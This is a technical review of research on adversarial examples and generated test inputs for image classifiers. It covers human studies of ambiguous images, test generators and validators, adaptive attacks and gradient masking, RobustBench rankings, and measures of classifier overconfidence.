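In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that changes within the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8 often alter an image's correct label, which researchers generally assume stays the same. They trained a series of classifiers to resist attack, and the best labelled 74% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. From the series, they predicted that this accuracy would level off at about 90%, however much computing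 power went into training.

Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study of how people see the 2,629 images that had fooled the best classifier. They found that 727 no longer fitted their original labels, and classed 39% of these as deceptive and the rest as ambiguous. They estimate that people would score only about 90% on attacked images if the original labels counted as correct. Excluding the 727 images from the 10,000-image test set would raise the classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

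The two 90% figures may agree partly by luck, since one is an extrapolation and the other comes from a small study. The finding also depends on which classifier is attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which perturbations fooled people more easily when made against a network trained to resist attack. Perturbations made against ordinary networks fooled people only when the viewers had little time to look. As classifiers improve, a larger share of their remaining "errors" may therefore come from inputs whose correct label has changed.

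*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) takes the more usual view that perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. Its experiments start from random noise and follow the gradient until a classifier is more than 90% confident of a class such as "cat". For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of one class. People see only noise in these images. Even the most robust networks tested assigned a far wider range of images to a class than people would.

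These results are compatible with those of Bartoldson and colleagues, who studied images close to real photographs. A robust classifier could make some of the same mistakes as people on such images and still be confident about a huge number of other images that mean nothing to people.

A small change can also alter the label people give without altering the classifier's answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes such attacks on handwritten digits. One attack limited how many pixels could change, and for 55 of 100 of its images, at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on the same new label. An ordinary robustness test would count the classifier's unchanged answer as correct, so asking people can reveal errors that the test misses. It can also show that some answers the test counts as errors are reasonable.

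### Showing people digits from a network's border

If the decision borders of networks resemble those of people, images near a network's border should divide human observers. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tested this on a large scale. (ANNs are artificial neural networks.) They trained a diffusion model on MNIST and steered it with five digit classifiers, using two kinds of guidance. For an image between a 3 and a 7, the losses are essentially:

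uncertainty guidance: −½ log p(3) − ½ log p(7)

controversial guidance: −log p_A(3) − log p_B(7)

Uncertainty guidance uses one classifier, and its loss is lowest when that classifier gives each of two digits a probability of 50%. Controversial guidance uses two classifiers, A and B, and its loss is lowest when A assigns 100% to a 3 and B assigns 100% to a 7. This loss is 1.39 if both classifiers assign 50% to each digit, but only 0.10 if each assigns 95% to its target digit. Controversial images therefore lie between the two classifiers' borders, where both classifiers are confident, so they are not borderline inputs for either one. If such an image has a single correct label, at least one of the classifiers is wrong.

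Many images near a border do not look like digits. Wei and colleagues therefore first asked a separate group of people whether generated images were digits, and trained a network to predict their answers. This network helped steer the diffusion model and filter its output, so the images in the main experiment were selected partly for how they looked to people.

The main experiment used 20,000 images, half from each kind of guidance. Participants chose a digit from 0 to 9, with no time limit. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 of the 400 participants for failing too many check questions. They report 19,952 images and 123,000 trials for the remaining 246, although their final count is 19,943 images and 116,715 trials, or about six answers per image. They sorted the images into three groups:

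- Success: at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits, and each of these digits got at least 10%.
- Bias: at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits, but one of these digits got less than 10%.
- Failure: less than 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits.

Nearly 80% of the images were successes or biases, so people usually saw at least one of the intended digits. How often they saw both depended on the pair. The success rate was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8.

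These success criteria are generous. With six answers per image, one dissenting answer is 17%, so an image would count as a success even if five people saw a 3 and the sixth pressed 7 by mistake. People also gave nearly unanimous answers for about half of the images. Pavlovic and colleagues, who also had about six annotators per image, found some disagreement on 40% of ordinary MNIST digits. The border images may therefore divide people only slightly more often than ordinary digits do, though the two groups of participants are not directly comparable.

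When two classifiers disagreed, people chose the digit predicted by a simple logistic regression model only about 20% of the time, compared with almost 60% for the two best convolutional networks. Disagreement can therefore simply mean that the weaker classifier is wrong.

### Predicting disagreement and tailoring images to individuals

A network's uncertainty initially predicted human disagreement poorly. For VGG, the rank correlation between the entropy of its output and the entropy of people's answers was 0.08, where 1 means that both rank the images in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Further training on the participants' answers raised the correlation to 0.74. Human disagreement can therefore be predicted from the image, but the network needed people's answers to learn how.

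The figure of 0.08 may understate how well VGG would do on ordinary digits. Wei and colleagues selected some images because VGG was uncertain about them and others because VGG was confident but another network classified them differently. Selecting images this way could hide a relationship that exists in unselected images.

Wei and colleagues also trained a separate version of each network on each participant's answers. This improved predictions of that person's answers by about five percentage points over the version trained on the whole group, and it helped for 241 of the 246 participants. They then tried to make images that two particular people would read differently. Eighteen people each labelled about 500 existing images, and the researchers trained a personal model on each person's labels. For each of 18 pairs, they used controversial guidance to generate about 180 new images, steering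 one person's model towards one digit and the other person's towards another.

The two people split between the two intended digits about three percentage points more often than with the earlier images. When they did, each person chose the digit intended for them about 12 points more often than before. Chance would give 50%, so if the earlier images were near that level, the new ones reached roughly 62%. The effect is real but modest, and most of what makes an image hard to read seems to be the same for everyone.

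In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with faces that a network placed between two emotions, such as fear and anger. They kept 1,678 images and 22,450 trials from 66 participants. Participants gave varied answers for most images, and further training on these answers raised one network's correlation with human disagreement from 0.26 to 0.85. But some of the disagreement may have arisen because participants saw each face for only 200 milliseconds.

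### Valid images with the wrong label

Software engineers face the same problem when they generate images to test a classifier. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) define a valid input as one that a human expert can confidently label with one of the task's classes. For an animal classifier, an obviously edited picture of a dog can therefore be valid, while a realistic photograph of a car is not. A valid input may still belong to a different class from the original, so they measured label preservation separately.

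The study compared five test generators. Each started from an image of a 5 or a pizza and changed it until the classifier gave a different answer. Each generator produced 100 images for MNIST, 100 for photographed house numbers and 20 for ImageNet. In all, 220 people took part, with two judging each image. In the table, the first figure is the share of images that people judged valid, and the second is the share of those that kept their original label.

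| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Lighting and patches of pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by adding noise | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | The latent code | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of an image generator | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
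| DeepJanus | The digit's outline | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

Almost every MNIST image from the two methods based on image generators was a valid digit, but only a little over half were still 5s. For house numbers, Sinvad produced mostly valid digits but changed the label of 91% of them, and the classifier may well have been right in most of these cases.

These figures leave out images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity. Those images were probably harder to judge, so the true shares of valid images may be lower. The assessors agreed on 74 of Sinvad's 100 house numbers and judged 67 of those 74 valid. If 9% of the 67 kept their label, people confirmed only about six of the 100 apparent errors.

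Riccio and Tonella also tested two automated validators, which accepted 84% of the images as valid on average. Each uses an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data and rejects images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. This measures resemblance to the training data, which is not always what people care about. People recognised 61% of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, but the validators rejected nearly all of them. On ImageNet, the validators accepted all of Sinvad's images, including some that people saw as meaningless patchworks.

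The validators agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match, but a program that approved every image would have agreed more often because most of the images were valid. Its average agreement would be 96% on MNIST and 81% on house numbers, compared with 83% and 76% for SelfOracle, the better validator. On ImageNet, both validators approved every image, so its agreement would be the same as theirs.

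### Three kinds of image generator

The five test generators differ in search method and in how they represent images. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) makes a cleaner comparison by using the same search with three kinds of image generator: variational autoencoders, GANs and a diffusion model. The search randomly changes latent codes, keeps and combines those that bring the classifier closest to an error, and stops at the first wrong answer.

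Two people judged each image, and 364 people took part in total. The table shows how many apparent errors people confirmed, meaning they judged the image valid and saw the original class in it. These results come from searches that used the larger of two step sizes.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
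| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Across the whole table, people confirmed 363 of 1,104 apparent errors, or 33%. When the search used a step one-tenth the size, it produced 715 apparent errors, and people still confirmed only 38% of them.

The diffusion model did best on colour photographs of objects and worst on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it adapted poorly to greyscale images after being trained on colour ones, but that would not explain its poor results on house numbers, which are in colour. Small changes to a digit's shape can also turn it into another digit, whereas a pizza has to change a lot before people call it something else.

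Some of the unconfirmed errors may be real, because an image counts as unconfirmed here if the assessors disagreed about its validity. Even so, a generator's raw error count is misleading. On house numbers, the diffusion model found the most apparent errors but had the fewest confirmed.

### Learning to predict human judgements

Asking people about every image is expensive, so in *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues trained a validator directly on human judgements. For the validator, DeepNaqqal, they replaced the final layers of an image classifier already trained on ImageNet and trained the new layers to predict whether people would find an image valid. The training data come from the study by Riccio and Tonella, with more images added for ImageNet.

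The table compares its agreement with people to that of other validators. The last row is calculated from Riccio and Tonella's results.

| Validator | MNIST | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal, all test generators used in training | 98.0% | 85.9% |
| DeepNaqqal, tested on a generator left out of training | 96.0% | 81.9% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model since superseded | 78.2% | 75.2% |
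| Approving every image | 96% | 81% |

On average, DeepNaqqal clearly beats the other validators, but its advantage over approving every image is small and almost disappears when the images come from an unfamiliar test generator. On DeepJanus's house numbers, which DeepNaqqal had not seen in training, it agreed with people 73.7% of the time, while approving everything would give 61%. It lost most of this gain by rejecting valid images from other generators. On ImageNet, it scored 96.1% with familiar generators, compared with 94.7% for the best autoencoder-based validator. With unfamiliar generators, it scored 92.9%, compared with 93.9% for the best autoencoder-based validator.

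Valid images are so common in these data that overall agreement is a poor measure of a validator. It would be more useful to know what share of the invalid images each validator catches and how many valid images it rejects.

DeepNaqqal also predicts only whether an input is valid. A generated 3 that began as a 5 is a valid digit, so DeepNaqqal should accept it even if the classifier correctly labels it a 3. Most of the valid house-number images had changed their label, so even a perfect validator would leave most of the false alarms there.

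### When a misclassification is a fault

A classifier's answer on a generated input is a fault if three conditions hold:

1. People recognise the input as belonging to the task.
2. They agree on its label, or on a short list of possible labels.
3. The classifier's answer is not one of those labels.

This test compares the classifier's answer with what people see, not with the label the generator was meant to draw. If the generator was meant to draw a 5 but everyone sees a 3 and the classifier answers "8", the classifier is wrong. Studies of label preservation do not count such cases because the label has changed, so they may miss some real faults.

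When an input is truly ambiguous, a classifier can reasonably choose any of the plausible labels, but its confidence may still be unjustified. If two thirds of people read an image as a 5 and one third read it as a 3, "3" is a defensible answer, but 99% confidence in it is not.

People also need to check the image from which a search starts. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, asked five people to judge each generated image before and after an attack, and counted an error only if a majority saw the intended class both times. In a typical experiment, the judges rejected about 53 of 192 images (more than a quarter) before the attack, although the classifier had recognised the intended class in all of them. If Dunn and colleagues had checked only that the classifier's answer changed, they would have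 missed these unreliable labels.

The number of judges matters as well. Suppose 70% of people would read an image as a 5 and 30% as a 3. Two judges would both answer "5" 49% of the time, and a majority of five would do so 84% of the time. The image would then pass as a clear 5, and a classifier that answered "3" would seem to be wrong. Requiring all five judges to agree reduces this risk to 17%, but if each judge has a 5% chance of pressing the wrong key, it also discards about 23% of clear digits. Recording how many people choose each label avoids setting a cutoff in advance and provides the probabilities needed to judge the classifier's confidence.

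## How defenders test a classifier with generated inputs

Developers use generated inputs to test how well a classifier resists attack, where its decision boundaries lie, and whether its confidence is justified on ambiguous inputs. Each test can mislead. An attack may fail because it did not suit the classifier, a borderline image may look meaningless to people, and a classifier that looks overconfident may be right.

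### An attacker that does not know about the defence

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN against classifiers trained on adversarial examples. One training method used the fast gradient sign method, a second added examples made against other networks, and a third used projected gradient descent. They trained AdvGAN against the original, undefended classifier, with no information about the defenses, and then tested its images on the defended versions. They call this a "weaker threat model".

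The table gives the range of success rates over the three training methods. "Optimisation" is a separate numerical search for each image.

| Classifier | Fast gradient sign method | Optimisation | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 1.6–4.4% | 3.0–4.6% | 5.6–8.0% |
| MNIST, model B | 2.7–9.0% | 3.0–4.5% | 5.8–7.2% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6–2.7% | 1.9–3.0% | 12.6–18.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.0–22.8% | 10.3–21.4% | 14.3–29.5% |
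| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 4.7–14.9% | 7.6–13.9% | 13.9–20.8% |

AdvGAN had succeeded 99.3% of the time against the undefended Wide ResNet. The drop to about 14–21% shows that its perturbations carried over poorly to a version of the classifier trained differently. A generator trained against the defended version could do more harm, because it could learn that version's own weaknesses.

The results could lead a defender to choose the wrong training method. On both CIFAR-10 networks, all three attacks succeeded most often against the classifier trained with projected gradient descent, usually the strongest of the three defences. This may be partly because such training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier at 87.14% accuracy before any attack. If Xiao and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a success, an attack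 that changed nothing would still succeed about 13% of the time against a classifier like that.

Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN had a higher success rate than the other attacks, and it did in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception is model B trained with projected gradient descent, where AdvGAN succeeded 6.6% of the time and the fast gradient sign method 9.0%.

AdvGAN also did better in a black-box version of the test, with success rates of 10.3–12.2% on MNIST against at most 3.5% for the other two attacks. But the comparison was uneven, because AdvGAN trained against a surrogate built from model B's outputs, while the other attacks generated their images against model A and relied on those images also fooling model B.

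A better guide to AdvGAN's strength is its result on the MNIST challenge, a public contest in which entrants attack a robust classifier from Mądry and colleagues. Here AdvGAN attacked the defended classifier itself. The figures are the accuracy that the classifier kept, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Attack | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.23–96.29% |
| Projected gradient descent | 93.66–93.79% |
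| Optimisation | 91.69% |
| AdvGAN | 88.93% |

AdvGAN caused errors on 11.07% of the digits, compared with at most 6.34% for projected gradient descent, the benchmark attack. A defender who had tested only with projected gradient descent would therefore have missed many of the classifier's errors.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. For example, if the defence blurs each image before classifying it, the attacker computes gradients through the blur too. If the defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker keeps that step when running the classifier but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

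Adaptive attacks matter because many defences make gradients useless without moving the decision border, a problem known as gradient masking. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 100 is enough to cause it. Suppose the true class has a score of 5 and the next two classes have 2 and 1. After multiplication, the true class leads by 300, and its probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient of the ordinary training loss to zero. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow, though every image is as far from the border as before.

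Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, so researchers commonly start with AutoAttack. It runs four attacks that need no tuning, and an image counts as resisted only if the classifier labels it correctly and all four fail. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) identifies two versions of projected gradient descent as its most powerful white-box parts. Both adjust their own step size. One raises the ordinary training loss, and the other raises a loss built to withstand rescaling:

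loss = −(score of the true class − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

One loss used in AutoAttack takes the correct class's score minus the highest other score, divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and negates the result. If the correct class scores 5 and the others score 2 and 1, the loss is −3/4. Scores of 500, 200 and 100 give the same loss, so multiplying the scores by 100 no longer hides anything from the attack. Another part of AutoAttack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error, which can expose a classifier whose gradients are misleading.

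According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard of the same name, AutoAttack found lower robustness than originally reported for almost all the defences in a large study. It can still miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack, one designed for a particular defence, would find. The leaderboard's maintainers treat the two kinds of attack as complementary and explain that adaptive evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition". RobustBench accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders and ranks each classifier by its lowest accuracy under any accepted attack.

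### Where the public rankings stand in 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms that AutoAttack is still the leaderboard's standard tool. In a copy of the CIFAR-10 table from April 2026, the classifier from Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first. It labels 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly, and 73.71% under attack with a budget of 8. The older classifier from Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.8% in their own tests under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Four published defences at the bottom of the table have between 0.00% and 1.35%, while a classifier with no defence has 0%.

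The same tables illustrate why adaptive attacks are necessary. Some entries add a component to a classifier already trained to resist attack. One such component, MeanSparse, removes small variations in the network's internal activity. The last row of the table below comes from RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Added component | Accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, best known |
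|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the first-placed classifier | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the fourth-placed classifier | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| A neural differential equation | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, the component appears to help when the classifier is tested with AutoAttack alone, but a stronger attack removes the whole gain. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack was projected gradient descent with BPDA. For the differential equation, adding perturbations made against the original classifier, which lacks the component, was enough. The final column is not proof that the components do harm, because researchers searched harder for errors in the modified classifiers than in the originals.

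*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 robust classifiers from the leaderboard and found none more recent than 2024. This may reflect a shortage of submissions more than a limit on what is possible. *VanillaBench* ranks by AutoAttack alone and therefore puts MeanSparse first, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, where the budget is 4.

Robust classifiers also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images, which the rankings do not show directly. Bunzel compared each robust classifier with a standard one of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. When only exact matches are counted, the gap is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

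### Why a failed generator proves little

A generator proposes one perturbation for each image, and the worst perturbation within the budget is at least as damaging:

largest loss within the budget ≥ loss at x + g(x)

An attack's success rate is a lower limit on how often the classifier can be made to err. If the attack succeeds on 11% of the images, at least 11% of them are vulnerable. The vulnerable share could still be anywhere from 0% to 100% if the attack never succeeds.

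Generators also have more ways to fail than per-input attacks. Training can collapse, the network can lack capacity, and a poorly chosen weight on the discriminator loss can keep the perturbations too small. If the defended classifier masks its gradients, neither the generator nor projected gradient descent gets a useful gradient from it.

Running several attacks on the same images can raise the lower limit on the classifier's error rate under attack, because an image is vulnerable if any one of them succeeds. On the MNIST challenge, AdvGAN caused errors on 11.07% of digits and projected gradient descent on 6.34%. Their combined rate could be anywhere from 11.07%, if AdvGAN succeeded on every digit that projected gradient descent did, to 17.41%, if the two attacks succeeded on entirely different digits. The average success rates don't show how much the two groups overlap, so testers need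 to record the outcome for each image.

An attack may have malfunctioned if its success doesn't rise with the budget, or doesn't approach 100% once the budget is large enough to erase the image. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without, so a transfer attack that beats a direct one suggests masked gradients, as happened with the differential equation. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, includes a check for masking that flagged 11 of 12 classifiers known to have the problem, though with only 12 cases the true detection rate could be as low as about 64%.

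### Mimicry's search for the border

Robustness tests count errors, while boundary tests look for inputs to which the classifier assigns nearly equal probabilities for two classes. Developers can use these inputs to see what separates the two classes. Mimicry, a tool from Weißl and colleagues, generates such images by mixing the latent codes of two classes.

It uses StyleGAN, a GAN whose first network converts the random code and the class label into an intermediate code with several layers. In one common version, the first three layers mostly control overall shape, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour. Mixing a car's code with a truck's therefore changes the outline if done in the early layers, and mainly the colour if done in the last ones.

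The search proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a class, draw a random code for it and generate an image. If the target classifier does not give that image the chosen class, draw again.
2. Find the class to which the target gives the second-highest probability. This is the rival.
3. Generate a code for the rival class.
4. Mix the two codes layer by layer, and generate an image from the result.
5. Use the target's output to score the mixture, and adjust the mixing weights with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates.
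6. Repeat until the target has made 15,000 predictions.

The mixture in each layer is:

w′ = κ · w_original + (1 − κ) · w_rival

The weight κ can differ between layers. With κ at 0.9 in the shape layers and 0.3 in the colour layers, a blue car would keep most of its outline and take on most of the truck's colouring.

Step 5 minimises two quantities. One measures how unequal the two leading probabilities are:

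imbalance = |p_original − p_rival| / (p_original + p_rival)

Probabilities of 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02/0.94, or about 0.02. The rival class can change during the search if another class's border turns out to be closer. The second quantity rewards mixing weights unlike those already tried, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. It compares only the weights, so it does not guarantee that the pictures differ.

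The imbalance can be a perfect 0 even when the image lies between no two digits in particular, as when the target gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.1. Weißl and colleagues catch such cases afterwards with a different measure, the straight-line distance from the target's full list of probabilities to (0.5, 0.5, 0, …). The even spread is 0.63 from that point, while a fairly confident answer of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.57 away.

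Mimicry needs only the target's output probabilities and a StyleGAN trained on the same kind of data. Because it doesn't use the target's gradients, it can test a classifier without access to its internals. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) follows the target's gradient back into the early layers of an image generator, searching for confident errors rather than ties between classes. Using gradients should make the search more direct, but it also makes the search vulnerable to gradient masking, which does not affect Mimicry in the same way.

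### How Mimicry compares with earlier tools

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with two older tools: DeepJanus, which alters a digit's outline, and Sinvad, which searches the codes of a variational autoencoder. They allowed each tool up to 15,000 predictions per image. In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024), more than 500 people made 18,000 judgements of 800 images and rated Sinvad's images as more confusing than those from other methods. When Kang and colleagues mixed up labels in the training data, Sinvad's border images revealed the problem sooner than the ordinary test set did.

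Mimicry's images were closer to the border than Sinvad's on all five datasets, though the difference on MNIST could be due to chance. They were also closer than DeepJanus's on the three datasets that DeepJanus can handle. The tools differed more in how often the class the search started from dropped out of the target's top two, which Weißl and colleagues also measured. This happened with at most 7% of Mimicry's images on any dataset. For Sinvad, the rate rose from 1% on MNIST to 59% on ImageNet, and for DeepJanus, from 2% on MNIST to 28% on house numbers.

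Mimicry was slower than Sinvad. On the four datasets of small images, Mimicry took about 80 seconds for 15,000 predictions, while Sinvad took 3 to 5. On ImageNet, Mimicry took almost seven minutes. The ImageNet test covered only the first ten classes, all fish or birds.

About 20 people per dataset then looked at ten images from each tool and selected every class they could recognise. Each cell in the table lists, in order, the share of judgements that named the original class, the share that named the rival, and the share that named any class at all.

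| Dataset | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.0%, 42.2%, 96.5% | 36.0%, 26.8%, 79.0% | 69.0%, 9.0%, 83.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 41.7%, 28.0%, 94.4% | 27.2%, 21.0%, 75.7% | 26.6%, 20.7%, 81.6% |
| House numbers | 24.0%, 32.5%, 86.5% | 13.4%, 23.3%, 67.3% | 32.8%, 7.8%, 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0%, 8.9%, 80.3% | 25.5%, 12.0%, 58.9% | Not tested |
| ImageNet | 18.8%, 6.4%, 71.1% | 24.3%, 6.4%, 70.7% | Not tested |

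Mimicry produced the highest share of recognisable images on all five datasets, though its lead on ImageNet was less than half a point. It ranked first on only two datasets for how often its images kept their original class. A lower rate is not necessarily a fault for border images, since people should see both classes in them.

It is unclear whether people saw both the original and the rival in the same image. Weißl and colleagues add the first two figures and call the sum "boundary preservation", which is 88.2% for Mimicry's MNIST digits. The sum would be much the same if half of the digits looked entirely like the original and the other half entirely like the rival. To show that the images are ambiguous, Weißl and colleagues would have to report how people's answers were divided for each image.

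On ImageNet, people recognised some class 71.1% of the time but one of the two intended classes only about 25% of the time, so they often saw a different animal. The target classifier may be evenly split between hen and ostrich on a picture that people take for neither. With ten images per tool, small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 71.1% and 25% is large.

Generated images can also fail to produce the classifier confidence a tester requested. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), in *Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty*, trained a GAN that takes the desired confidence as an input. When they requested a confidence of 0.7 on MNIST digits, the classifier's actual confidence varied widely across the generated images. Testers therefore have to measure the classifier's confidence on every image instead of relying on the requested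 value.

### Pulling the codes towards the average

Unusual latent codes tend to give strange pictures. Many GANs therefore offer truncation, which moves each code part of the way towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ · (w − w̄)

At ψ = 1 the code does not change, and at ψ = 0.5 it moves halfway to the average. If one entry of the code is 3 and its average is 1, a ψ of 0.6 moves it to 2.2. Lowering ψ makes the pictures more typical but also more alike.

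Typical pictures are easier for people to label but may be less likely to reveal a classifier's mistakes. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured this effect with two searches. One mixes codes as Mimicry does, but repeatedly halves an interval to find the smallest mixture that changes the target's answer. The other lowers ψ step by step, without mixing, and stops when the target's answer first changes.

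For each setting, the researchers collected 25 images that had changed the target's answer. Two assessors then decided whether each image was still a valid example of its original class. If it was, the target's new answer was wrong, so the image counted as a confirmed error. "Seeds" are the random codes the search had to try. In the adaptive setting, ψ falls only as far as each seed requires.

| Search and setting | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
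|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 11 of 25, 504 seeds | 23 of 25, 431 seeds | 13 of 25, 275 seeds |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 of 25, 455 seeds | 24 of 25, 392 seeds | 17 of 25, 158 seeds |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 17 of 25, 448 seeds | 25 of 25, 526 seeds | 16 of 25, 118 seeds |
| Mixing, adaptive ψ | 15 of 25, 161 seeds | 22 of 25, 169 seeds | 13 of 25, 255 seeds |
| Lowering ψ only | 19 of 25, 499 seeds | 25 of 25, 93 seeds | 16 of 25, 266 seeds |

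Moderate truncation helped most on MNIST, where confirmed errors rose from 11 to 20. With 25 images per setting, the difference between 20 and 17 could easily be chance, so the results suggest that some truncation helps but don't show how much is best. The adaptive setting needed many fewer seeds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it did not help on CIFAR-10, where it confirmed no more errors than mixing without truncation and needed almost as many seeds.

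Truncation moderately reduced the variety of the images. On MNIST, the average perceptual distance between confirmed images fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6.

Merabishvili and colleagues also report a "fault rate", which they define as the share of validated images that the target mislabels. But the figures in their table are the number of confirmed images divided by the number of seeds. For MNIST without truncation, 11/504 gives the reported 2.18%. This figure helps in planning how long a search will take, but it does not measure how often the classifier errs, because a more efficient search would raise it even if the classifier stayed the same.

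The assessors saw each image's original class and answered yes or no. This is easier than naming the class unprompted, and it probably produces more agreement. Someone told that a scrawled digit is a 4 may accept that, even if they would otherwise have called it a 9.

### Scoring overconfidence

If an image is truly ambiguous, a good classifier should hesitate over it. Teixeira and colleagues turn this into a test with images from AmbiGAN, their generator trained to make the average output of 50 small classifiers close to 0.5. They run a new classifier on these images and calculate its hubris:

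hubris = 1 − exp(−KL(outputs ‖ reference) / KL(uniform ‖ reference))

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and "uniform" stands for a classifier that outputs random numbers between 0 and 1. The reference is an output of 0.5 for every image, so a classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a hubris of 0. Teixeira and colleagues describe a score of 1 as total overconfidence.

The formula does not quite determine how to calculate the divergence. Taken literally, a spread of outputs would be infinitely far from a reference concentrated at a single point. A natural reading takes each image separately and compares the classifier's two probabilities, p and 1 − p, with ½ and ½:

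KL = ln 2 + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

Averaging this over all values of p between 0 and 1 gives ln 2 − ½ = 0.193, the denominator. For complete certainty, the last two terms vanish and the divergence is ln 2 = 0.693. The highest possible hubris is therefore:

1 − exp(−0.693 / 0.193) = 0.97

On this reading, no classifier can reach 1. If a classifier gave every image the same confidence, its score would be:

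| Confidence on every image | Hubris |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 0.96 |
| 100% | 0.97 |

Teixeira and colleagues tested two large pretrained networks, ConvNext and the vision transformer ViT, adapted to each two-class task. Accuracy here means accuracy on the ordinary data.

| Task | ConvNext accuracy | ConvNext hubris | ViT accuracy | ViT hubris |
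|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 and 8 | 99.95% | 0.97 | 99.07% | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dress and T-shirt | 98.30% | 0.96 | 93.97% | 0.80 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia and normal | 95.38% | 0.97 | 90.63% | 0.92 |

ConvNext was more accurate on every task and also had higher hubris. Its hubris scores of 0.96–0.97 are at the ceiling, so it was almost completely certain about nearly every image. Differences between these scores mean little, since 0.96 and 0.97 could correspond to confidences of 99% and 99.99%.

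### Confident answers that may be right

Nobody labelled AmbiGAN's images, so some of ConvNext's confident answers may be correct. Each of the 50 small classifiers learned from a fraction of the data, and a more accurate network could recognise digits that they could not.

The effect on the score could be large. Suppose half of the images are clear to people and each of the others is evenly balanced between two classes. An ideal classifier would be certain about the first half and output 0.5 for the second. Its average divergence would be 0.347 and its hubris score 0.83, higher than ViT's score on clothing. If four fifths of the images were clear, its hubris score would be 0.94. The hubris score alone therefore cannot show whether ConvNext is overconfident or just better at the task.

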